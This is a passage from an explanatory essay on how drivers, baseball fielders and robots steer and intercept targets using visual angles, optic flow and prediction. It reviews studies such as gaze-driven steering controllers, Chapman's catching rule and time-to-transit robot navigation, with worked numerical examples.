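Here φ is the angle of the steering wheel, θ_far and θ_near are the visual directions of a far and a near point on the road, and a, b and c are constants. The first two terms turn the wheel whenever either point drifts sideways. The last term keeps turning it until the near point is straight ahead again. According to *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path* (Nguyen and Benderius, 2025), the near point controls the car's position in the lane and the far point controls its heading.

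### One angle and one constant

An even simpler rule uses one point. The yaw rate, which is how fast the car's direction of travel turns, is proportional to the angle h between that direction and the point:

yaw rate = k·h

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the driver wants to pass over a waypoint 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. The angle h is arctan(2/20), or about 0.10 radians. Li and Cheng give the curvature of the arc that leads to a target as 2 sin h/d, where d is the straight-line distance. Here the curvature is 0.0099 per metre, so the arc's radius is about 101 metres. Multiplying the curvature by the speed gives a yaw rate of about 0.10 radians per second, so k must be about 1 per second.

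It looks as though the driver would need to know the distance to set k. For any waypoint, the yaw rate that puts the car on the arc is

2v sin h/d

If the driver always steers by a point T seconds away, d is equal to vT. Distance and speed then drop out of the rule, and the required yaw rate is (2 sin h)/T, or roughly 2h/T. With T fixed at two seconds, that is about h per second at any speed. If the driver doesn't look a fixed time ahead, the required yaw rate depends on both distance and speed. At the same speed and angle as before, a waypoint 40 metres away requires only 0.05 radians per second, and one 10 metres away requires 0.20.

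Drivers keep only roughly to a fixed look-ahead time. In the experiment with the winding path, they looked on average 2.6 seconds ahead at 40 kilometres per hour, 2.1 at 53 and 1.8 at 66. The ideal k would rise from about 0.8 to 1.1 over that range. Drivers also need some sensitivity to speed and distance to pick a point at about the right time ahead, even if neither enters the steering rule.

The rule behaves a little differently when the driver keeps using the same waypoint as it comes closer. The waypoint's sideways offset from the car's line of travel then shrinks at a rate of k times the offset. With k at 1 per second, an initial offset of 2 metres shrinks over two seconds to 2e⁻², or 0.27 metres, and the car passes slightly wide of the waypoint. A larger k brings the car closer to the waypoint but makes the car turn too sharply whenever the driver looks further ahead, so no single value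 of k is right for every way of choosing where to look.

### Steering a simulated car with recorded gaze

In *Can gaze control steering?* (2023), Tuhkanen, Pekkanen and colleagues tested whether the direction of a driver's gaze contains enough information to steer by. They used drivers' gaze, recorded in two simulator experiments, as the only steering input to simple controllers.

In one experiment, 11 people drove at 8 metres per second through a slalom of three waypoints, set 8 metres apart and alternately 0.75 metres to the right and left of the lane's centre. In the other, 16 people (15 in the analysis) drove at about 10.5 metres per second through a long series of S-bends with a radius of 50 metres. They saw only waypoints on the ground, each appearing two seconds ahead.

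One controller used the rule above, yaw rate = k·h. The other was a pure-pursuit controller, a standard design in vehicle automation, which also uses the distance of the point and calculates the arc to it:

yaw rate = k · 2vx/(x² + z²)

where x is how far the point lies to the side and z how far it lies ahead. For the waypoint in the example this gives the same 0.10 radians per second, with k equal to 1. Both controllers smoothed their output so that the car could not change direction instantly. The researchers fitted k and the amount of smoothing to the slalom, then used the same values on the S-bends.

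Both controllers drove the slalom well. Their paths were about 0.2 metres from the human ones on average, and their yaw rates correlated with the drivers' at about 0.85. On the S-bends, where the track was 3.5 metres wide, the average error was 0.51 metres for pure pursuit and 0.71 for the simpler rule, and the car spent under 2 per cent of the time off the track with either controller. Pure pursuit failed one run completely, ending up more than 10 metres beyond the edge. Many of the failures seem to have happened when a driver glanced near the horizon, because a tiny change of angle there moves the point on the ground a long way.

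The fitted k for the simpler rule was 2.23, not 1. A value of 2.23 suits a point about 0.9 seconds away, and the slalom's waypoints were only one second apart. On the S-bends, a point on the path two seconds ahead lies 0.21 radians from the heading, and the car needs to turn at 0.21 radians per second to stay on the bend. A controller with k at 2.23 would turn at more than twice that rate. The simulated car did drift towards the inside of the bends, and Tuhkanen and colleagues think the high k was the likely cause. The simpler rule therefore still depends on distance, because the right value of k depends on how far ahead the point is.

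The controllers were much worse at predicting how one run differed from another. If a driver passed the middle of the S-bend track unusually far to the left, the controller using that driver's gaze was hardly more likely to do so (the correlations were 0.06 and 0.10). In the slalom, only the third waypoint had a moderate correlation, just under 0.5, and the researchers have no explanation for it. The weak correlations could be due to noise in the eye tracker, glances unrelated to steering, or the drivers' use of peripheral vision and memory.

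The study shows that gaze contains enough information for a simple controller to steer by, but it gives little reason to think that drivers steer this way. The same controllers did slightly better when the researchers gave them the visible waypoints instead of the gaze data, with average errors of 0.16 and 0.17 metres on the slalom and 0.27 and 0.37 metres on the S-bends. A human driver had also chosen every point that the gaze-driven controllers steered by, so those controllers benefited from whatever the driver knew about the road.

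Evidence from monkeys suggests that steering towards a point does not require looking at it. Egger, Engelhardt and Britten (2010), in *Monkey Steering Responses Reveal Rapid Visual-Motor Feedback*, trained three macaques to steer towards a dot that occasionally jumped sideways. The monkeys usually looked at the dot before they began to steer, but the timing of the eye movement did not predict when steering began. One monkey also learned to steer while staring at a different spot. This hardly changed the first part of each turn, up to its peak, but made the rest slower and larger. A monkey can therefore start a turn using the visual direction of a point that it sees only in peripheral vision.

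### When the next point is missing

The second experiment in *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* tested whether drivers respond only to what they can see. If they did, they would have no reason to look at an empty patch of ground. Twelve people drove along a curving track across featureless grey ground, guided only by waypoints that were due to appear every 0.75 seconds, two seconds ahead. A quarter of the waypoints never appeared. An earlier waypoint was always in view, so drivers could have kept looking at that.

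Just before the next visible waypoint appeared, 11 of the 12 drivers looked more at the gap where the missing waypoint should have been than at the waypoint before it. They shifted their gaze there about 0.12 seconds later than usual. During a quarter-second window late in the gap, drivers made a rapid eye movement on 29 per cent of occasions, compared with 41 per cent when the waypoint was there.

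Where drivers' eyes landed varied with the missing waypoint's position on the screen, which changed with the car's position and direction. The average correlation was 0.67. The size of the eye movements also tended to match what each gap required, though more weakly, at 0.36. These results don't fit well with drivers simply repeating their last eye movement or looking at the part of the screen where waypoints usually appeared, neither of which requires prediction. A more complicated sequence of stored eye movements could still produce the results, but it would rely on memory, just as a model of the path does.

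This is the best evidence here that drivers represent the path ahead, but the representation can be very simple. The analysis covered stretches of constant curvature, where a driver who remembered the spacing of the waypoints and the curve through the last few could work out where the next one belonged. The researchers think that simple representations of the future path would be enough. The driver does not need to represent an object, because the missing waypoint had never been on the screen, so there was no particular thing to remember. The experiment also concerns the eyes, and the researchers do not claim that drivers steer without using what is directly visible.

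The same paper also cites earlier occlusion studies as evidence for internal models. In those studies, drivers kept control of a car for several seconds with no view. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a driver may get through a short gap in vision without adjusting the wheel. A car travelling at 10 metres per second on a straight road, with its heading wrong by one degree, drifts sideways by only about half a metre in three seconds. On a bend of constant radius, the driver can hold the wheel where it is. To test for a model of the path, the gap has to include a change in the road.

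Blocking part of the view is closer to what happens in ordinary driving. Ueda and colleagues used the A-pillar, the post between the windscreen and the front side window, to block the view. Nineteen people drove a right-hand-drive Toyota Prius around a circle with a radius of 30 metres at about 40 kilometres per hour. When they drove clockwise, the pillar hid the distant part of the course. Steering became less smooth, but the car kept its position in the lane just as accurately, as Land and Horwood had found when they hid the distant road in a simulator.

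The same people also used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target, with the cursor invisible for 8.3 seconds in some trials. The more a person's tracking worsened when the cursor was invisible, the more smoothness their steering tended to lose when the pillar blocked their view of the road (r = 0.49). Ueda and colleagues conclude that drivers make up for the missing view by predicting what the car will do when they turn the wheel.

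A correlation of that size in 19 people is suggestive at best, and the study had funding from Toyota. The two directions also differed in where the driver sat relative to the turn, and so perhaps in the forces the driver felt. Even if the conclusion is right, the internal model relates movements of the steering wheel to movements of the car, and need not include the road ahead or anything on it. The drop in smoothness is also surprising, because on a perfect circle drivers could have remembered everything about the distant road from the previous lap. They may rely on the far view even when memory would be enough.

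### Changing lanes

To change lanes, a driver turns towards the new lane, then turns the other way to bring the car parallel to the road. The single-point rule produces both turns without any plan. Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second, with k at 1 per second, steers by a point that stays two seconds ahead in the middle of the next lane, 3.5 metres to the right. At first the point lies 0.175 radians to the right of the heading, so the car turns right. After about 1.6 seconds the car has moved 1.2 metres across and is heading straight for the point. The point then lies to the left of the heading, so the car turns left. It overshoots the middle of the new lane by about 15 centimetres, then settles in the middle.

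The driver begins the second turn only on seeing the point cross to the other side, so a driver with no view of the road would get no signal to begin it. Wallis and colleagues reported in 2002 that drivers fail to complete a lane change without visual feedback. They turn towards the new lane and straighten the wheel, but leave out the opposite turn, so the car continues at an angle across the road. In the example, a driver who lost the view after 1.6 seconds and only straightened the wheel would cross another full lane in about three seconds.

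This is strong evidence that drivers neither store a lane change as a complete sequence of movements nor work out the sequence from an accurate internal model of the car, because a driver who did either would make the second turn in the dark. The result is compatible with the experiment on missing waypoints, since a driver may know roughly where the path goes next without knowing which steering movements will keep the car on it.

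A driver may take a "snapshot" of the error and carry out the whole adjustment from that, or may keep measuring the error throughout. Egger and colleagues describe this as one of the main unsettled questions about steering. They point out that people can adjust their steering quite accurately even when they lose much of the view.

The behaviour of Egger and colleagues' monkeys suggests that they kept measuring their error as they turned. The monkeys began to turn about 300 milliseconds after the dot jumped by 5 to 25 degrees, and were usually back on target within about a second. Across trials with the same size of jump, a monkey at any moment in the turn was turning harder than usual if it had been further off target than usual 250 to 350 milliseconds earlier. A monkey working from a single snapshot could not make that correction. Past error accounted for at most about 60 per cent of the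 variation in turning, so something else also affected the turns.

Drivers may not correct continuously, however. Nguyen and Benderius had people drive through bends in virtual reality and analysed the eight who completed all ten runs. They broke the steering wheel's movement into 2,084 separate corrections, about 26 per run. Each was a single quick movement lasting 0.28 to 0.69 seconds, and the corrections often overlapped. On this account, a driver ignores small errors and acts once an error seems large enough to matter. The monkey data don't rule this out, since corrections that began at slightly different moments on each trial would look continuous when averaged over hundreds of trials.

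Nguyen and Benderius also estimated what prompted the corrections. They measured the average direction in which the lane's image moved across the driver's eye. If the lane ahead flows straight down, the car is on course, and a sideways slant means it is turning too much or too little. Corrections correlated most strongly with this slant after a delay of 0.14 seconds, and with the car's heading error after 0.44 seconds. When the experimenters made the steering wheel invisible, both delays grew by about 0.17 seconds.

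The shorter delay is close to the fastest people can respond to anything they see, which suggests that current information controls steering directly. Nguyen and Benderius take the longer and more variable delays with the invisible wheel as a sign of prediction, and conclude that drivers combine prediction with direct control. The inference from longer delays to prediction is shaky, because people may respond late for many reasons other than consulting an internal model. The optic-flow measure also no longer predicted corrections well when the analysis included the start and end of each bend, where the road changes and prediction would help drivers most.

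### Choosing what to steer by

None of these findings requires drivers to represent objects. Eye movements to the missing waypoints require some memory of the path, and the A-pillar results may require a model of how the car responds. To measure lane flow, the visual system must pick out the lane, but that takes only grouping, as with an expanding patch.

But all the rules start with a point that someone or something has already chosen. Tuhkanen and colleagues analysed only the slalom trials in which people had to drive over the waypoints, not those in which they had to avoid them, because a driver may look straight at an obstacle in order to miss it. A controller that followed the driver's gaze would run into the obstacle. The angle to a point does not determine whether to steer towards it, just as tau does not determine whether to brake. The driver has to recognise whether the thing at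 that point is one to drive over or avoid, but does not have to tell one pothole from another.

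## Catching a moving target

A baseball outfielder has only a few seconds to run to where the ball will come down, and for most of its flight the ball is a speck. Psychologists call this the outfielder problem. In the traditional solution, which *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* traces to work by Saxberg, the fielder perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, uses them to simulate its flight internally, and runs to the predicted landing point. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could get to the same point without predicting anything.

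### Chapman's rule

Suppose the ball flies towards the fielder at a horizontal speed u and takes a time T to come back down to eye level. Without air resistance, its height above eye level at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A fielder standing at the landing point is a horizontal distance u(T − t) from the ball. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle α is its height divided by that distance:

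tan α = ½gt(T − t) / u(T − t) = gt/2u

The remaining time, T − t, cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. The rate is also constant for a fielder who starts somewhere else and runs at constant speed to meet the ball, because the distance left to run is also proportional to T − t. The table shows the tangent for a ball that travels horizontally at 20 metres per second and lands 80 metres away after four seconds.

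| Fielder | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at 70 m | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 | Ball passes overhead |
| Stands at 80 m | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 | Catch |
| Stands at 90 m | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 | Ball drops in front |
| Starts at 90 m, runs in at 2.5 m/s | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | Catch |

The reasoning also works in reverse. If the fielder runs so that tan α equals ct, for any constant c, the horizontal distance to the ball is always its height divided by ct, so the distance reaches zero when the height does. The fielder must be able to run fast enough to keep the tangent rising steadily, but does not need to know the strength of gravity, and the ball need not follow a parabola. Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018), in *No free lunch in ball catching*, prove the result for cases where drag or wind alters the ball's horizontal motion.

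The fielder doesn't need to know c either. It is enough to notice when the tangent is speeding up and run back, or when it is slowing down and run forward. Researchers call this optical acceleration cancellation.

Fielders are bad at describing a ball's flight. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2021) cites an experiment in which expert players judged when a ball coming straight at them reached its highest point. For four-second flights, their estimates were about 1.7 seconds too late, just before the ball arrived. Seen from the landing point, the ball's elevation angle keeps rising until the end, so the players seem to have reported when the angle peaked instead of the height. This is hard to reconcile with an accurate internal simulation of the ball's path.

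### Targets that move sideways

Chapman's rule covers balls hit straight at the fielder. For balls hit to one side, Chapman suggested keeping the ball's bearing (its horizontal direction from the fielder, relative to a fixed line on the ground) constant.

A chaser will catch a target on the ground if the direction to the target stays the same while the distance shrinks. Suppose a child is 12 metres ahead and running to the right at 3 metres per second. An adult running at 5 metres per second can angle their path to match the child's speed to the right. The adult then moves forward at 4 metres per second and catches the child in three seconds. The adult can correct course by turning further right if the child's bearing drifts to the right, without working out any of these numbers.

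Zhao and Warren (2017), in *Intercepting a moving target*, concluded that people who walk to intercept something are normally guided by current information, even though such a path looks as if the chaser had predicted where the target was going. Holding a bearing is harder than it sounds because, as Höfer and colleagues point out, the chaser has to keep track of how their own body turns to know whether the bearing has changed.

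In 1995 McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a rival rule for fly balls, the linear optical trajectory. The fielder runs so that the ball's image climbs along a straight line against the background where the ball was hit. If α is the ball's elevation angle and β is the horizontal angle between the ball and the place it was hit from, the ratio of tan α to tan β stays constant. Supporters of the rule find it implausible that a fielder controls the vertical and horizontal angles separately. McLeod, Reed and Dienes defend separate control in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*. In their theory, the fielder keeps the elevation angle rising at a decreasing rate and independently controls how fast they have to turn to keep watching the ball.

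### Changing the flight of the ball

In ordinary play, the two rules and trajectory prediction all send the fielder along similar paths. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight so that the three would lead to different paths. The participants were eight baseball and four softball players from university teams, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010). Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010) describes how they wore headsets and ran freely in a room 40 feet square while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves.

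A fielder who relied on an early prediction would have kept running to the original landing point. Under the linear-trajectory rule, a change in the ball's vertical motion would also have changed how the fielder ran sideways, because the rule ties the two angles together. Under optical acceleration cancellation, it would have changed only how the fielder ran forwards and backwards. The players' movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation and contradicted the other two accounts. Warren told Brown University (2010) that the finding goes against popular models in which people carry the world and its physical laws in their heads.

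That goes further than the experiment supports. Aguado and López-Moliner object that a fielder who predicts can also look again and revise the prediction, and would then change course when the ball did. The experiment is strong evidence against a prediction made early and never revised, but much weaker evidence against one that the fielder keeps updating.

Optical acceleration cancellation holds up well outside the laboratory. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite research in which fielders maintained it even for pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolic. But Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, point out that earlier studies supporting it ignored the catcher's own acceleration and the delay between seeing and moving. Aguado and López-Moliner report that simulations including both did not match real catches. The rule also doesn't explain how fielders know when to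 give up. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether they can catch a ball. A driver has the same problem with tau-dot, which does not show whether the brakes are strong enough.

### Gravity and the timing of the hand

A catcher has to get to the ball and then close the hand at the right moment. The evidence for prediction is stronger for the timing of the hand than for getting to the ball.

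Tau equals the time to contact only at constant speed. Suppose a ball is 1.5 metres above a catcher's hand and already falling at 2 metres per second. Tau is 0.75 seconds, but gravity speeds the ball up and it arrives after 0.39 seconds. The error shrinks as the ball gets closer, but with 0.2 seconds to go tau is still about 50 milliseconds too long. Le Séac’h, Senot and McIntyre cite experiments by Lacquaniti and Maioli in 1989 in which people caught falling objects with better timing than ignoring the acceleration would allow. Lacquaniti and Maioli proposed that people anticipate the effect of gravity.

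In orbit, a ball drifts at constant speed, so tau gives the exact time to contact. A catcher who relied on tau should do better there than on Earth. But in 2001 Joseph McIntyre and colleagues reported that astronauts prepared to catch the ball too early, as if they expected it to accelerate. Nothing in the ball's motion suggested acceleration, so this is good evidence that people bring an expectation about gravity to the task. The expectation may be quite limited, though. A catcher could make a fixed correction for things that come from above, without simulating the flight.

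### Known size and altered gravity

An outfielder can't make much use of tau until late in the flight. Aguado and López-Moliner report that people discriminate rates of expansion poorly below about 0.004 radians per second. The image of a baseball approaching a stationary fielder at 20 metres per second does not expand that fast until the ball is about 19 metres away, roughly one second before it arrives.

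Knowing the size of the ball gives the fielder something to go on much earlier. If the ball has diameter s and its image spans an angle θ, its distance is about s/θ. Just after launch from eye level, the elevation angle rises at a rate α̇ equal to the ball's vertical speed divided by that distance, so the vertical speed is sα̇/θ. A ball stays in the air for twice its vertical speed divided by g. Putting these together gives the total flight time:

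T = 2sα̇/(gθ)

The fielder can measure α̇ and θ, but has to supply s and g. Similar formulas give the landing point.

In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) tested whether people use such estimates. They analysed data from eleven people who wore a headset and ran to intercept a virtual football launched from 40 metres away. The ball always landed 3 metres from where the participant had started, but gravity and the ball's size varied by 10 per cent in either direction. The ball vanished after 90 per cent of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had come back down to eye level.

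Chapman's rule does not take gravity into account, so for a given landing point and flight time, the ideal run is the same however strong gravity is. Real controllers never cancel the optical acceleration perfectly, so Aguado and López-Moliner also simulated a fielder following the rule. Its paths did not change with gravity the way people's did, and adding adjustable parameters did not help. Their own model, which keeps updating its predictions, fitted better and also accounted for slightly more of the variation in running speed, about 98 per cent compared with 94 to 96.

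The data fit best if people assumed a gravity weighted 19 per cent towards Earth's value and 81 per cent towards the simulated one. People therefore seem to have picked up most of the simulated gravity from what they saw. When the simulated gravity is 10 per cent stronger than Earth's, this weighting makes the estimated flight time only about 2 per cent too long. The experiment is better evidence that people predict the target's motion than that they have a built-in value for gravity.

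People relied more on prior knowledge once the ball had disappeared. Their button presses fitted a model that gave a weight of about one half each to Earth's gravity and the normal size of a football. They pressed too early for large balls, as they would if they took them for normal-sized balls that were closer. The ball's size had no reliable effect on the paths they ran while they could see it.

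People therefore seem to use what they know about footballs mainly when they have lost sight of the ball. But the experiment is limited as a study of outfielders because participants ran only a few metres, got no feedback and never had to make a catch.

### When catching rules emerge from prediction

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, asked what an ideal predictor would do. Their simulated catcher has an internal model of the ball and of itself. It estimates the ball's position and velocity, and the uncertainty of those estimates. The estimates get worse when the ball is far away or off to the side of the catcher's gaze. The catcher chooses where to run and where to look, and it runs faster forwards than backwards. At every step it plans a sequence of actions that balances the chance of a catch against effort and uncertainty, carries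 out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

The first test copied an experiment with people, in which a ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. The simulated catcher kept its eyes on the ball and ran along a curved path, as people do. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, the bearing stayed constant to within 5 degrees, and the ball's image followed a nearly straight line. The model contained no instruction to do any of this. The same patterns appeared when the researchers doubled all the distances.

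Next, the ball flew over the catcher's head and too far away to reach by running backwards or sideways. The catcher turned its back, sprinted, and turned round again near the landing point. Good outfielders reportedly do something similar. None of the rules described the simulated catch, even at the end, when the catcher was watching the ball again. To make this catch, the simulated catcher has to keep an estimate of the ball while it is out of view. This estimate is partly an object representation, although with only one ball, the catcher never has to tell one object from another.

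Belousov and colleagues then used a similar scenario, in which the catcher had to cover about 14 metres in three seconds. They varied the catcher's reaction time relative to the ball's flight time, and the randomness of the ball's motion relative to the error in seeing it. When reactions were slow and the ball was predictable, the catcher ran straight to the landing point without checking. When the ball was unpredictable, the catcher turned to look several times on the way. When reactions were slow and the ball was unpredictable, the catcher missed. An outfielder with a delay of about 0.2 seconds in a three-second flight has plenty of time to watch the ball, but the catcher behind home plate often has only a fraction of a second and may have to rely on prediction.

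The results show that an agent can follow the catching rules closely while predicting at every step, but not that people predict, since a fielder using Chapman's rule would run much the same way with far less computation. The model also starts from noisy estimates of the ball's position in space and, as Aguado and López-Moliner note, leaves out how a fielder would get those estimates from an image.

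### Angles compared with positions

Höfer and colleagues compared controllers that start from different measurements. The position-based controllers estimate the positions of the ball and the fielder, predict the landing point from a model of the ball's flight, and send the fielder there. The angle-based controllers combine versions of Chapman's rule with a constant bearing. Both kinds keep observing the ball. The simulated fielder could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and reach 11 metres per second, and the ball left the ground at 20 to 40 metres per second. In two dimensions, the fielder started up to 15 metres in front of or behind the landing point.

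Both kinds of controller did well under ideal conditions. The position-based ones coped better with random noise, and the angle-based ones coped better with air resistance that the flight model left out.

Noise is a problem for Chapman's rule because acceleration is hard to measure. If the fielder measures the tangent 60 times a second, as in the simulation, with an independent error of about 0.001 each time, an acceleration calculated from three successive measurements will typically be wrong by about 9 per second squared. The true value after one second is about 0.03 for the fielder standing at 90 metres in the table. A position-based controller can reduce such errors by combining each measurement with its model's prediction.

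Höfer and colleagues designed two angle-based controllers that avoid calculating acceleration. One measures how fast the tangent rises at the start of the flight and holds that rate. The other compares an averaged rate with one from slightly earlier. This partly answers the objection that people perceive visual acceleration too poorly to use Chapman's rule. The first controller can go wrong if the initial rate is inaccurate. In one simulation the rate was about 10 per cent too low, and the fielder ran away from the ball for 0.8 seconds before turning back to make the catch.

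Without air resistance, a ball hit at 30 metres per second and 45 degrees would land 92 metres away. Drag shortens the flight by more than 20 metres, so a position-based controller whose model omits drag predicts that the ball will land farther away than it does. A fielder who keeps the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising at a steady rate needs no correction for drag, because this strategy leads to the ball wherever it lands. A position-based controller that models drag correctly also avoids the error, so the error comes from the incorrect model rather than from prediction itself.

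The two studies varied different things, so these findings need not conflict with those of Belousov and colleagues, whose catcher relied less on prediction when the ball moved unpredictably. That catcher always works with estimated positions, and the noise affects how often it needs to look at the ball. Höfer and colleagues let every controller look all the time and changed what it measures.

They also prove that the tangent's future values cannot be predicted from its current value alone, and that the same is true of its rate of change and its acceleration. For example, two balls can be at the same elevation while one is climbing much faster. A fielder who keeps only the current angle can therefore control the catch but cannot predict it. Chapman's rule can also be learned. The researchers had an optimisation program search for a way to turn camera input directly into running, in two dimensions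 and without a model of the ball, and it found a policy equivalent to Chapman's.

### How much prediction people need

In a 2015 review of research on walking and hand movements, Zhao and Warren concluded that an internal world model is neither necessary nor sufficient for action at normal levels of performance. They argued that people need current visual information and that it is enough on its own. When people lose sight of a target, they fall back on simpler and less accurate strategies.

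The evidence that prediction is not sufficient is strong. Drivers who cannot see the road leave out half of a lane change, and Zhao's walkers turned by a constant angle when the moving target was hidden. There is also a good case that prediction is not necessary for a fielder who has the ball in view and enough time to reach it. That case is weaker for closing the hand, where the astronauts' mistake suggests that prediction is part of normal catching, and it fails when a fielder can reach the ball only by turning away from it.

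Márquez and Treviño (2026), in *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, argue that a mix of prediction and reaction fits the evidence better than either alone. They put the delay before a visually guided correction to an arm movement at 90 to 130 milliseconds, and the full loop from seeing to moving at 150 to 250 milliseconds, in which time a ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 3 to 5 metres. In their view, people start in roughly the right direction for where the target will be, then correct as they see more. The balance between prediction and correction depends on the task and on how uncertain people are. Tau is one of several cues, and it doesn't help when, for example, a target crosses the field of view without expanding.

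Their review concentrates on people steering a cursor with a joystick, so it bears more directly on how people time hand movements than on how outfielders run to a ball. They also caution that the shape of a path can't prove how the movement was controlled. A movement that runs ahead of the target may come from an internal model, a control rule that never represents the future, or a learned habit. Zhao's walkers came to adjust their heading before the target changed speed, which they could have learned from repetition alone.

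Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an internal model. Dickson (2021), in *Book Review*, reports two requirements from Fajen's survey of the field. A model has to reproduce what happens in the outside world, and it has to stand in for some part of it. Belousov and colleagues' catcher meets both requirements when it sprints with its back to the ball, while a walker who turns by a fixed angle when the target disappears meets neither. The expectation that falling things speed up is somewhere in between, since it captures one regularity of the world and can improve the timing of a catch while the ball is still visible.

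## Robots controlled by image features

Roboticists write the control rule themselves, so they know which variables the robot uses, whereas researchers who study drivers and outfielders have to infer the rule from behaviour. If the robot succeeds, those variables were enough for the task in that setting. But the designers may have supplied things that an animal has to find for itself, such as the goal, the points to track or the kinds of obstacle to expect.

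### Balancing the image motion on two sides

Honeybees fly down the middle of a corridor by keeping the optic flow equal on both sides. A wall at a distance d to the side of an agent moving at speed v streams past at a rate v/d, so the image of the nearer wall moves faster. Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues give a control law that lets a robot do the same:

F_L − F_R = k(W_L − W_R)/(W_L + W_R)

F_L and F_R are the forces on the left and right sides of the robot, and k is a constant. W_L and W_R are the total lengths of the flow vectors in the left and right halves of the image.

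Suppose a robot moves at 0.3 metres per second along a corridor 2 metres wide, half a metre from the left wall. Points on the walls level with the robot move past at 0.6 radians per second on the left and 0.2 on the right. The difference between these rates divided by their sum is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, so the robot pushes harder on its left side and turns right, towards the middle. At twice the speed, both rates double and the fraction stays the same. In this simple case, the fraction equals the robot's distance from the centre line divided by half the corridor's width, although the robot measures neither length.

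Duchon, Warren and Kaelbling (1995), in *Ecological Robotics*, described a small mobile robot that avoided obstacles and played tag using only optic flow. Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues describe two such robots. The smaller had a 60-degree field of view, processed four frames a second and could travel safely at 4 centimetres per second. The larger had a 110-degree field of view, processed ten frames a second and managed 30 centimetres per second. Both wandered through poorly lit rooms with chairs, people and wires on the floor. They had no maps and planned no paths, and nothing inside them could usefully be interpreted as a symbol for an object.

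The balancing law was not quite enough for the smaller robot, which sometimes strayed into the dark under tables, so its designers added two reflexes. One stopped and turned the robot when it detected no flow. This was needed because a dark or blank wall produces no flow, so the balancing law turns the robot towards it. The other reflex stopped and turned the robot when tau indicated an imminent collision. This was needed because a robot heading squarely at a textured wall gets equal flow on both sides, so the balancing law doesn't turn it.

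In simulation, robots with a 60-degree field of view often got stuck in corners. Those with a field of view wider than 180 degrees also did worse, because they kept reacting to obstacles they had already passed. A robot without memory cannot keep track of which obstacles it has passed, so the designer has to choose a field of view that excludes them.

### Steering by time-to-transit

A robot can also use tau for points that it will pass without hitting. A point's time-to-transit is the time until the robot draws level with it, if speed and heading stay constant. With a forward-facing camera, this equals the point's distance r from the centre of the image divided by the rate at which r grows.

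Baillieul and Kang (2021), in *Visual Navigation with a 2-pixel Camera*, consider a vehicle with just two light receptors, one looking ahead to the left and one to the right. The vehicle turns at a rate

u = k(τ_left − τ_right)

where a positive u means a left turn. If each receptor looks 45 degrees off the heading, a vehicle half a metre from the left wall of the same corridor picks up a point half a metre ahead on that wall and one 1.5 metres ahead on the other. At 0.5 metres per second, the two times are 1 second and 3 seconds, so the vehicle turns right. They report a proof that, for any positive k, the vehicle settles on the centre line from a range of starting positions and headings.

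The proof assumes an endless corridor in which every point on the walls is a detectable feature, and receptors that measure time-to-transit instantly and exactly. Ordinary cameras track only a limited number of features from frame to frame, and any turn of the camera moves those features across the image. For example, if a robot moves straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second and a point is 2 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, the true time-to-transit is 4 seconds. Turning towards the point at only 3 degrees per second raises the measured value to about 8 seconds, and turning away at the same rate lowers it to about 2.6 seconds.

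In *Visual Navigation Using Sparse Optical Flow and Time-to-Transit*, Boretti, Bich and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by having the robot measure only while it drove straight. In one simulation, it drove straight for 0.4 seconds to sense, then turned for 0.25 seconds using those measurements. The robot therefore steers partly from memory, but it only has to remember a few numbers for a quarter of a second.

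The designers divided the camera image into five regions. They left the central one out of the balancing because time-to-transit is noisy there, and compared the left and right regions in pairs. When only one wall had enough visible features, the robot held its time-to-transit at a value chosen in advance. A sudden jump in time-to-transit could reveal a bend.

In laboratories in Turin and Boston, a wheeled robot called a Jackal steered towards the centre of test corridors and got round corners. Boretti and colleagues show its paths but give no success rate. They built the courses from packing boxes, and the visual features the robot used were mainly the edges and corners of post-it notes. The experiments therefore show that the method works on a real robot when there are many visual features, but they provide little evidence about how it would work with plain walls.

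### Moving a camera until the image matches

In image-based visual servoing, a robot moves its camera until chosen features reach chosen places in the image. The goal can be a picture taken from where the camera should end up. The error is s − s*, where s holds the features' current image coordinates and s* holds the desired ones. *Robot Arm Reaching Based on Inner Rehearsal* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) also uses this form.

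To reduce the error, the controller needs to relate the camera's movement to the movement of each point in the image. Sanket, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GapFlyt*, give the equations for a stationary point with image coordinates x and y:

ẋ = (xV_z − V_x)/Z + xyΩ_x − (1 + x²)Ω_y + yΩ_z

ẏ = (yV_z − V_y)/Z + (1 + y²)Ω_x − xyΩ_y − xΩ_z

V_x, V_y and V_z are the camera's speeds to the right, down and forwards, and the Ω terms are its rates of rotation about those three axes. Z is the depth of the point, meaning how far ahead of the camera it lies. The coefficients of the six speeds form two rows of a matrix L, and each further point adds two more. For the first coordinate, the row is

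[−1/Z, 0, x/Z, xy, −(1 + x²), y]

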